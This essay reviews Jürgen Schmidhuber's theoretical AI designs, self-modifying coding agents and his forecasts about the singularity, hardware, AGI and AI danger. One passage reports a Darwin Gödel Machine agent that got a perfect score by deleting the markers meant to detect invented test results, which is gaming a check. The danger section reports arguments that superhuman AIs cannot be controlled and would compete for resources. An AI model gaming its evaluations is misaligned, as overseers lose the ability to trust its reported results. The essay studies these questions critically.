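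The result is still remarkable. The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes time proportional to n²·⁸¹. Nobody knew whether a method proportional to n² log n existed. If one does, and a proof of it exists, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered it.

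The constant c is the problem, because the first process has to go through all the shorter proofs before it reaches the one it needs. If that proof is 200 bits long, enumeration takes about 2²⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, steps. Hutter's formula also counts the time for checking each proof, which adds at least several more zeros. Even without the checking, a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need 5 × 10³⁴ years. A 200-bit proof is very short, equivalent to 25 characters of ordinary text. Schmidhuber himself put the constant slowdowns of such methods at "typically ≫ 10^1000", and 10^1000 corresponds to a proof of some 3,300 bits, which is still only a few lines.

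In 2012 he argued that "almost all" problems are large enough for the constant not to matter. This is correct in the mathematical sense of "almost all", which means all but finitely many. But if the best program for a problem takes n² steps on an input of n items, its running time reaches 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ steps only when n is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and no computer could store such an input. If the best program takes 2ⁿ steps, an input of 200 items is enough, but the program then needs about 10⁶⁰ steps. Either way, every case that anyone could ever solve is among the finitely many exceptions, so the argument doesn't support the claim that the theorem is a blueprint for a machine.

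Hutter was more careful, warning that notation which ignores constants can be "severely misleading". He suspected that the search for asymptotically fastest programs tends to produce programs that are slow at practical sizes. He suggested two remedies. One is to save the state of the proof search between inputs, so that its c steps are run only once, but 10⁶⁰ steps are too many to run even once. The other, to replace blind enumeration with a cleverer theorem prover, is much more promising.

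The reason is easiest to see in Levin's universal search, a 1973 method that divides computing time among programs according to their prior probability. Its total running time is roughly that of the right program divided by that program's probability. Without prior knowledge, a 200-bit program has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, which slows the search by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. If a trained model gave the program a probability of one in a million, the slowdown would fall to 10⁶. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) pursues this idea by replacing the universal Turing machine in Levin's guarantees with large language models, which encode probabilities over programs. This is probably the best modern defence of the tradition Schmidhuber was promoting. But nearly all the work then lies in getting good probabilities, which the 2002 theorem does not help with.

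### The Gödel machine

Hutter's proof searcher is fixed, so its constant overhead never goes away. In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), the searcher is part of the code that the machine may rewrite.

The machine starts with two programs. A *solver*, which can be any ordinary learning method, interacts with the environment, while a *proof searcher* looks for improvements. The searcher uses axioms that describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, whatever is known about the environment, the rules of logic and probability, and a *utility function* such as expected total reward until the end of the machine's life. The axioms can also describe the machine's initial code without circularity, because a program can contain the instructions for printing itself.

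The searcher produces rewriting code paired with a proof. It runs the rewriting code only after proving a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the new code at a given moment has higher utility than keeping the old code. The rewrite may change anything, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite *globally optimal* because leaving the old code in place means continuing to search, so the value of that option already includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. Suppose the solver would earn 90 if it never changed, but continuing the search is worth 100 because a good rewrite is likely to turn up. The machine then rejects a rewrite worth 98, although it beats the present solver, and accepts one worth 101. The theorem is hard to fault given its assumptions, which include the consistency of the axioms, but "global" is relative to the utility function, the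 axioms and the initial searcher.

The same comparison protects the machine's goals. A rewrite could install a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards for nothing, but the searcher would first have to prove that this is an improvement according to the present function. The machine can still change its goals if it finds such a proof. Schmidhuber notes that it may also make itself stupid by deleting most of its software, including the proof searcher, if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible.

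Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose the solver is AIXI(t,l), which has to finish its enormous preparations before it acts, and the environment gives a reward for every press of a lever. A short proof may show that it is better to stop preparing and start pressing. For harder cases, the initial searcher tests short programs that write proofs, instead of testing the proofs directly. If a 60-bit program can write the required 10,000-bit proof, finding it takes about 10¹⁸ times the program's running time, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. The Gödel machine still has to do this search with its original searcher before it can improve the searcher, so it can remove its constant only after it has found a first useful proof.

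Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets another limit, because the machine must ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement. Schmidhuber was not worried, since if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong, because engineers routinely adopt improvements they have tested but cannot prove, and so did Schmidhuber. His *success-story algorithm* of the 1990s let a learner modify itself, measured the reward that followed, and undid changes that had not made reward come faster.

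A more technical objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). According to Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove "if S is provable here, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove this for every S could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. This creates a problem for an agent that acts only on proofs and wants to build a successor that does the same. To approve the successor without checking each of its future actions, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. It cannot do this if both use the same axioms. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only one with still weaker axioms.

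Schmidhuber guards against destructive later rewrites by requiring the first rewrite to be provably good for all the rewrites that follow. If the new code keeps acting on its own proofs, Löb's theorem seems to obstruct this kind of proof. The obstacle does not rule out every rewrite, since the case for pressing the lever does not depend on trusting any later proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around it, though they considered the problem only partly solved and left it open for agents that reason with probabilities. Hutter had encountered a related difficulty in 2002, when Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him that his algorithm cannot be proved correct within its own proof system.

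Schmidhuber admitted that the designs were not yet practical. The 2003 paper ends with the question of which theorems to add as axioms to get a practical machine with a small initial constant, which largely leaves open how to build one. Chalmers (2012) made this practical gap his main point when he replied to the 26 articles written in response to his own. He said he lacked the expertise to judge the Gödel machine fully, but advised caution about "bold claims by AI researchers advocating their own frameworks". It gave him pause that implementation lagged "so far behind the theory", and he asked for evidence that a version capable of starting an intelligence explosion could be built within a century. He did not engage with the mathematics, which does not show whether such a version could be built in that time.

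The word "blueprint" is therefore too strong, because a builder can work from a blueprint. Hutter and Schmidhuber had defined what an ideal problem solver would do and proved that some of these definitions are consistent with finite computers. Chalmers's claim that "no-one has come close" undervalues these theoretical achievements. It was more defensible as a judgement about usable algorithms in 2010, although the recurrent and convolutional networks of the time turned out to be closer than either man's argument required.

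### Learning to think

Schmidhuber also had a practical programme that did not depend on proofs. He set it out in *On Learning to Think* (November 2015), which combines two recurrent networks. A *world model* learns to predict everything the agent experiences, including its rewards, and a *controller* chooses the agent's actions.

In Schmidhuber's design, the controller has connections into the world model and learns to send it signals and use its responses. For example, it might learn to extract an abstract fact about how objects fall without simulating any particular fall. He thought the more obvious approach, using the model to simulate possible futures step by step and pick the best, was too slow and too dependent on the model being right in every detail. He justified his design with the same theory that underlies AIXI. If the model already contains most of the information needed for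 a task, the program that extracts it can be much shorter than one that solves the task from nothing, and short programs are easier to find. Such a short program may not exist for a given task, and the paper supports the design with arguments rather than experiments.

To gather informative data for the world model, Schmidhuber used a reward for curiosity, an idea he had worked on since 1990. The controller gets extra reward when the world model improves. Suppose the model needs 1,000 bits to encode a batch of observations, and after more training needs only 900 for the same batch. The controller then gets a reward of 100 for collecting them. It gets no reward for observing a blank wall, because the model has nothing left to learn about it, or for observing random noise on a screen, because no amount of training makes the noise shorter to encode. If the controller were rewarded for surprise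 alone, it would watch the noisy screen forever. The curiosity reward also suggests an answer to AIXI's trouble with exploration, since it gives an agent a reason to try actions that look bad given its current beliefs, though the design comes with no comparable guarantee.

### From proofs to tests

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine but tests self-modifications rather than requiring proof that they are beneficial, on the premise that such proof is impossible in practice for most of them. Sakana AI, which Schmidhuber joined in 2026, helped develop it.

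The system begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent examines its failures, proposes a change to its own code and produces a modified copy. The system tests each copy's coding ability, adds those that still work to an archive, and picks the parents of the next generation from that archive. It favours high scorers but can also pick weaker agents, because their descendants may be good. The language model stays the same, and only the code around it evolves, which comprises its tools, its instructions and the way it checks its work.

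On SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports from open-source projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The experiments also showed a drawback of relying on scores instead of proofs, since such a system accepts any change that raises the score. In one run meant to stop agents from inventing results for tests they had not carried out, an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented results. A Gödel machine with the right axioms would reject such a change because it would not increase the true utility.

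Schmidhuber co-authored the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wenyi Wang and colleagues, October 2025), which stays closer to his theorem. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. They therefore choose which agent to modify next based on the test results of its whole *clade*, which is the agent and all its descendants. The 2003 target theorem also values a rewrite by everything that follows from it, but the original system required a proof, while the new one estimates that value from a sample of descendants.

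In a comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started from an agent that solved 40.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. The two-task difference could easily be chance, but the newer Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time (517 hours against 1,231). In a longer run, its best agent solved 61.4% of the full set of 500 tasks, using the small language model GPT-5 mini. These gains depend on a language model that could already program. That ability came from training a large neural network on human text and code, which is not part of the 2003 design.

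## His forecasts and how they have fared

The universal designs had no expected completion date, but Schmidhuber did give dates for what he expected machines to achieve, and some of those dates have passed.

### Omega

In his January 2012 Lausanne talk, *When creative machines overtake man*, Schmidhuber predicted that 40,000 years of human-dominated history would converge around 2040. He calls this point Omega, a term he took from the Jesuit philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Others call it the singularity.

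Schmidhuber argues from a series of dates. The first is 40,000 years before Omega, and each later date is a quarter as far from Omega as the one before. He says each date marks the next big chapter in the history books.

| Years before Omega | Date | What he places there |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 38,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 10,000 | 8000 BC | Agriculture, first villages |
| 2,500 | 460 BC | Greek science and democracy, major religions |
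| 625 | 1415 | Renaissance, printing, voyages of exploration |
| 156 | 1884 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, modern chemistry |
| 39 | 2001 | The web, cheap computers, mobile phones |
| 10 | 2030 | Left open |

Later steps would fall in 2037 and 2039, with infinitely many more before 2040. Schmidhuber does not say what the turning point due around 2030 will be, so no event since the talk can confirm or refute the series.

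In 2006, Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* had forecast an earlier date. It started from the intervals between advances in computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623. Charles Babbage's idea of a programmable computer came about two centuries later, the theory and first working machines a century after that, and the World Wide Web half a century later, in 1990. Halving the interval again gave a "next radical change" by 2015. The remaining intervals (12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on) add up to another 25 years, so the series ends in 2040, though he gave the range as 2030 to 2040.

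He did not say what the change of 2015 would be. One could count the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, or argue that nothing around 2015 compares with the web. The same paper has a second series, counted in human lifetimes of 80 years, whose next step falls in 2020. With two dates five years apart and no named event, almost any big advance of the decade would fit the forecast.

Schmidhuber chose the events himself, and he chose them loosely. The lifetime series of 2006 halves the remaining time at each step instead of quartering it, so it has twice as many turning points. The 2012 talk omits some of these, including the steam-based industrial revolution and writing, which he had called the most important invention of recorded history. In 2006 he also allowed each date an error of not much more than 10%. The events listed at 640 years before Omega should then fall between about 1336 and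 1464, but they include the Mongol Empire, which was at its largest in the late 13th century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517.

The series is also weak evidence for when Omega will come. Moving Omega to 2100 hardly changes the three oldest entries. The next entry moves to 1475, between Gutenberg's Bible and Columbus's first voyage, and the one after that to 1944, around the time of the first electronic computers and the atomic bomb. These dates fit history about as well as Schmidhuber's, but they put the next turning point in 2061.

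Schmidhuber raised the most serious objection himself in 2006. He wrote that memory and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, so that important events always seem to crowd towards the present. A historian in 1525 could have noted printing in 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted the end of history for 1540. Schmidhuber added that he would be 77 in 2040 and very much wanted to see Omega, which might lead him to find patterns that suit him. He did not mention either caveat to the Lausanne audience.

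Schmidhuber (2012) kept the memory objection in an updated version of the paper, which appeared with two hostile replies. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello wrote that he had "tendentiously picked" advances to suit his own kind of AI, and that faster computers do not supply the right programs. They thought neural networks were good for low-level tasks like reading handwriting. They also called automatic programming "wholly and embarrassingly stalled" and promised to take notice when a machine could debate them in real time, but neural networks can now write programs and debate in real time.

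### Computing power per franc

Schmidhuber was confident about Omega partly because he expected hardware to keep getting cheaper. In 2006 he expected computers to become roughly 1,000 times faster per decade. In 2012 he put the gain per decade at 100 to 1,000 times per Swiss franc, or 100 times per dollar. In a March 2015 Reddit Q&A, excerpted in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he predicted that computers in 2035 would be more than 10,000 times faster at the same price if Moore's law (the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip) held. A 10,000-fold gain over two decades is 100 times per decade, the bottom of his earlier range.

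Even a factor of 10,000 over twenty years looks too high. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI compared 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it grows by a factor of 16 per decade and 256 over twenty years. Chips have gained further speed on neural networks by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, so the shortfall is smaller for AI.

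One of Schmidhuber's own recent estimates also implies that computing has become cheaper more slowly than he forecast. In September 2026, he wrote that computing had been 100,000 times more expensive at the time of his experiments with self-modifying programs, which began in 1994. Over roughly thirty years, that is a factor of about 46 per decade.

Schmidhuber's hardware forecasts moved later once he assumed a slower rate of progress. In 2006 he expected single machines to approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay he wrote for a conference in Berlin, he assumed a tenfold improvement every five years. He expected cheap networks the size of one human cortex in 25 years, or around 2042, and cheap computers matching all human brains "a few decades later". Some of the delay may be because the 2017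 dates are for affordable machines and the 2006 dates are not. But the hardware he had once expected by Omega now seemed likely to arrive well after it.

### From a billion connections to a trillion

On Reddit, Schmidhuber said that large LSTM networks had about a billion connections and that "soon that will be a trillion, at the same price". He added that matching the human brain, with perhaps a thousand trillion, might take another decade or so. This timeline was optimistic even by his own price forecast of a hundredfold gain per decade, at which a thousandfold gain takes fifteen years. In 2017 he still put the largest LSTMs at about a billion connections, so his trend implied a trillion in 2032.

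Networks of that size arrived sooner. *Links for 2026-02-06* (2026), a digest of AI news, lists Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific reasoning with a trillion weights. The weights are divided into 512 groups called *experts*, and the model uses only eight groups, or 22 billion weights, for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). An ordinary LSTM with a billion connections uses all of them at every step. Intern-S1-Pro is a thousand times larger than such an LSTM but, by that measure, does only 22 times as much work per step.

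The price of training rose, though. One of the LSTM successes on Schmidhuber's 2015 list, a Google system for translating English into French, had trained for about ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Companies reached the scale Schmidhuber predicted largely by spending far more money, which was not part of his forecast.

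He was also wrong about the type of network. Schmidhuber called recurrent networks "the ultimate NNs" because they are general computers that can run any program. The large language models described in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) use the *transformer*, a design published in 2017. An LSTM has to finish one step of a sequence before it can start the next, while a transformer in training compares all the items of a text with each other at once, which suits graphics chips much better. When a transformer writes, it does feed each new word back in as input, so the complete system contains a loop of sorts. Being quick to train turned out to matter more than being a general computer in principle. Schmidhuber didn't foresee this, although he had argued that hardware mattered more than algorithms.

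His forecasts about tasks have fared much better. He expected many problems in language, speech recognition and video analysis, and combinations of them, to "perhaps soon become trivial". His example was a network that learns from video what it means for a cat to fall from a tree. Current models routinely transcribe speech, translate, and answer questions about pictures and video. For two or three years the forecast was also right about the method, because LSTM did some of this work at first. In the 2017 essay Schmidhuber reported that LSTM had greatly improved Google's speech recognition in 2015, was at the core of Google Translate from 2016, and produced 4.5 billion translations a day at Facebook.

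He was more cautious about longer periods. When someone asked where machine learning would be in 5, 10 and 20 years, he skipped the ten-year question as too difficult. For 2035 he described huge recurrent networks that learn continually from speech, text and video, but said he had "no idea what is going to happen" to society. He compared a person predicting the future of humankind to a neuron predicting what its brain will do.

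### As clever as a capuchin

According to Cho, Schmidhuber said at a panel discussion in July 2015 that he believed there would be machines with animal-level intelligence in ten years. His example was the capuchin monkey, which effortlessly plans a series of smaller goals to get a fruit at the top of a tree, such as walking to the tree, climbing it and grabbing the fruit.

Cho was paraphrasing from scribbled notes, so the exact wording is uncertain. However, Schmidhuber read Cho's summary and corrected two other points but not this one. The deadline was therefore July 2025.

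Whether he was right depends on what counts as fulfilling the forecast. Software agents now break long tasks into smaller ones, in programming for example, which fits his description of the skill. But a capuchin does this with a body, in a forest nobody has prepared for it, and learns without a teacher. In his reply to the 2012 paper, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a test closer to what a capuchin does, in which a robot would build a toy crane from Meccano parts by looking at a picture. He doubted that Schmidhuber's work, despite its success in benchmark tests, would help close the gap between machines and squirrels, nest-building birds or toddlers.

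By this standard the forecast failed, and Schmidhuber's later remarks are consistent with that. In 2017 he expected an AI as smart as "a little animal" within "not so many years", and thought human-level AI might come soon after monkey-level AI. In a post that OKX had republished by July 2025, the month the ten years ran out, he wrote, "AGI? One day, but not yet." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most tasks. He also wrote that the only AI that works well is "the one behind the screen", and that no AI-driven robot could get a plumber's certificate. When he joined Sakana AI in September 2026, he called physical AI the future of intelligence.

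People who sell hardware for robots also say the breakthrough is still to come. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was "around the corner". A year later, according to Fortune (2026), he said it was "nearly here".

The forecast seems to have been wrong about the order of events. Schmidhuber expected AI to reach the level of small animals, then monkeys, then humans. Instead, machines learned to write essays and computer programs before they could do what a monkey does in a tree. This allows very different views of how close general AI is. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who sat on the same panel as Schmidhuber in 2015, now expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Schmidhuber's standard is harder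 to meet because he says AGI requires mastery of the physical world.

### "Almost there"

*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 email interview, contains his boldest forecast. The interviewer asked how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days. Schmidhuber rated the probability as high over the next few decades, mainly because he thought some of his group's work "seems to be almost there", citing the Gödel machine, universal AI and his curious, creative programs. He also thought research on scaling down universal AI might "soon" produce practical general problem solvers running at a few trillion instructions per second, which he considered roughly comparable to a brain.

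Ordinary graphics chips have long passed that speed, and nobody has built such a solver from those designs. Schmidhuber also co-founded a company, NNAISENSE, in Lugano in 2014. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) gives its aim as the first practical general-purpose AI. BloombergQuint's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget* described it as a start-up with 25 employees that might conceivably beat California and Beijing to AGI. According to Startupticker, its early customers included the German asset manager ACATIS, which used its programs for financial prediction. In October 2025, ACATIS (2025) announced that it had bought the whole company, which would now develop a "Large Investing Model" exclusively for its new owner. A small company can change direction for many reasons, especially money, but "almost there" had suggested faster progress in 2011.

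The broader idea, that programs would improve themselves, has held up better. In a technical note of September 2026, Schmidhuber wrote that everyone was now talking about it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and that some start-ups had built their brands around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine became a better programmer by rewriting its own code, but its underlying language model stayed the same, and no jump to superhuman ability followed.

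The few decades are not over, so the forecast could still come true. In the same note, Schmidhuber wrote that self-improvement in software had become practical, but that the full version would also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world. Unless software alone can make the whole jump, it would depend on the speed of factories and mines and could not happen within hours.

### Danger

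Schmidhuber does not expect humans to stay in charge. On Reddit he guessed that there is "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans" that pursue their own goals. In 2011 he had called attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI that accepts any goal, many users would give it different goals, some in conflict with human ones. The AIs whose goals best help them multiply and gather resources would then come to dominate, and the survivors would decide in hindsight which values were good.

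One reader of the interview saw a contradiction, because if an AI can become massively superhuman within days, the first one to do so could take over before any rivals appear. Schmidhuber's forecast of competition among many AIs requires the recipe to spread faster than the first machine improves, and he gives no reason to expect that. When a Reddit user asked whether it would be better not to publish such a recipe, he did not answer directly but said that the biggest threat to humans would, as always, come from other humans.

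Schmidhuber hopes that very smart AIs will find people boring. Humans take more interest in other humans than in ants, and they have not exterminated ants, though they kill the few that invade their homes. Robots would also do better in space, where there is far more sunlight and material than on the Earth's surface. The ant comparison is less comforting than he makes it sound, because builders destroy ant nests without taking any interest in ants. His hope also fits badly with his 2011 argument. If competition favours the AIs that gather the most resources, those that leave the Earth alone are at a disadvantage, and the first ones will have to start here, with the power stations and chip factories that people use.

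Most of the panel in July 2015 thought it was a mistake to focus on the fear of AI. Kevin Murphy of Google called it a huge distraction from problems like climate change and inequality, and Bengio and LeCun agreed. Neil Lawrence worried more about a few companies controlling the world's data. Hassabis wanted people to be ready rather than afraid. In the first version of his summary, Cho wrote that Schmidhuber had concluded there was nothing to worry about. Schmidhuber replied that he would never say so, since "sick humans" could train a child-like AI to be a child soldier. He only hoped for some protection from the far more capable AIs of the distant future, and expected commercial pressure to keep the early ones friendly.

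Some of the others have since changed their views more than he has. In May 2023 Bengio and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
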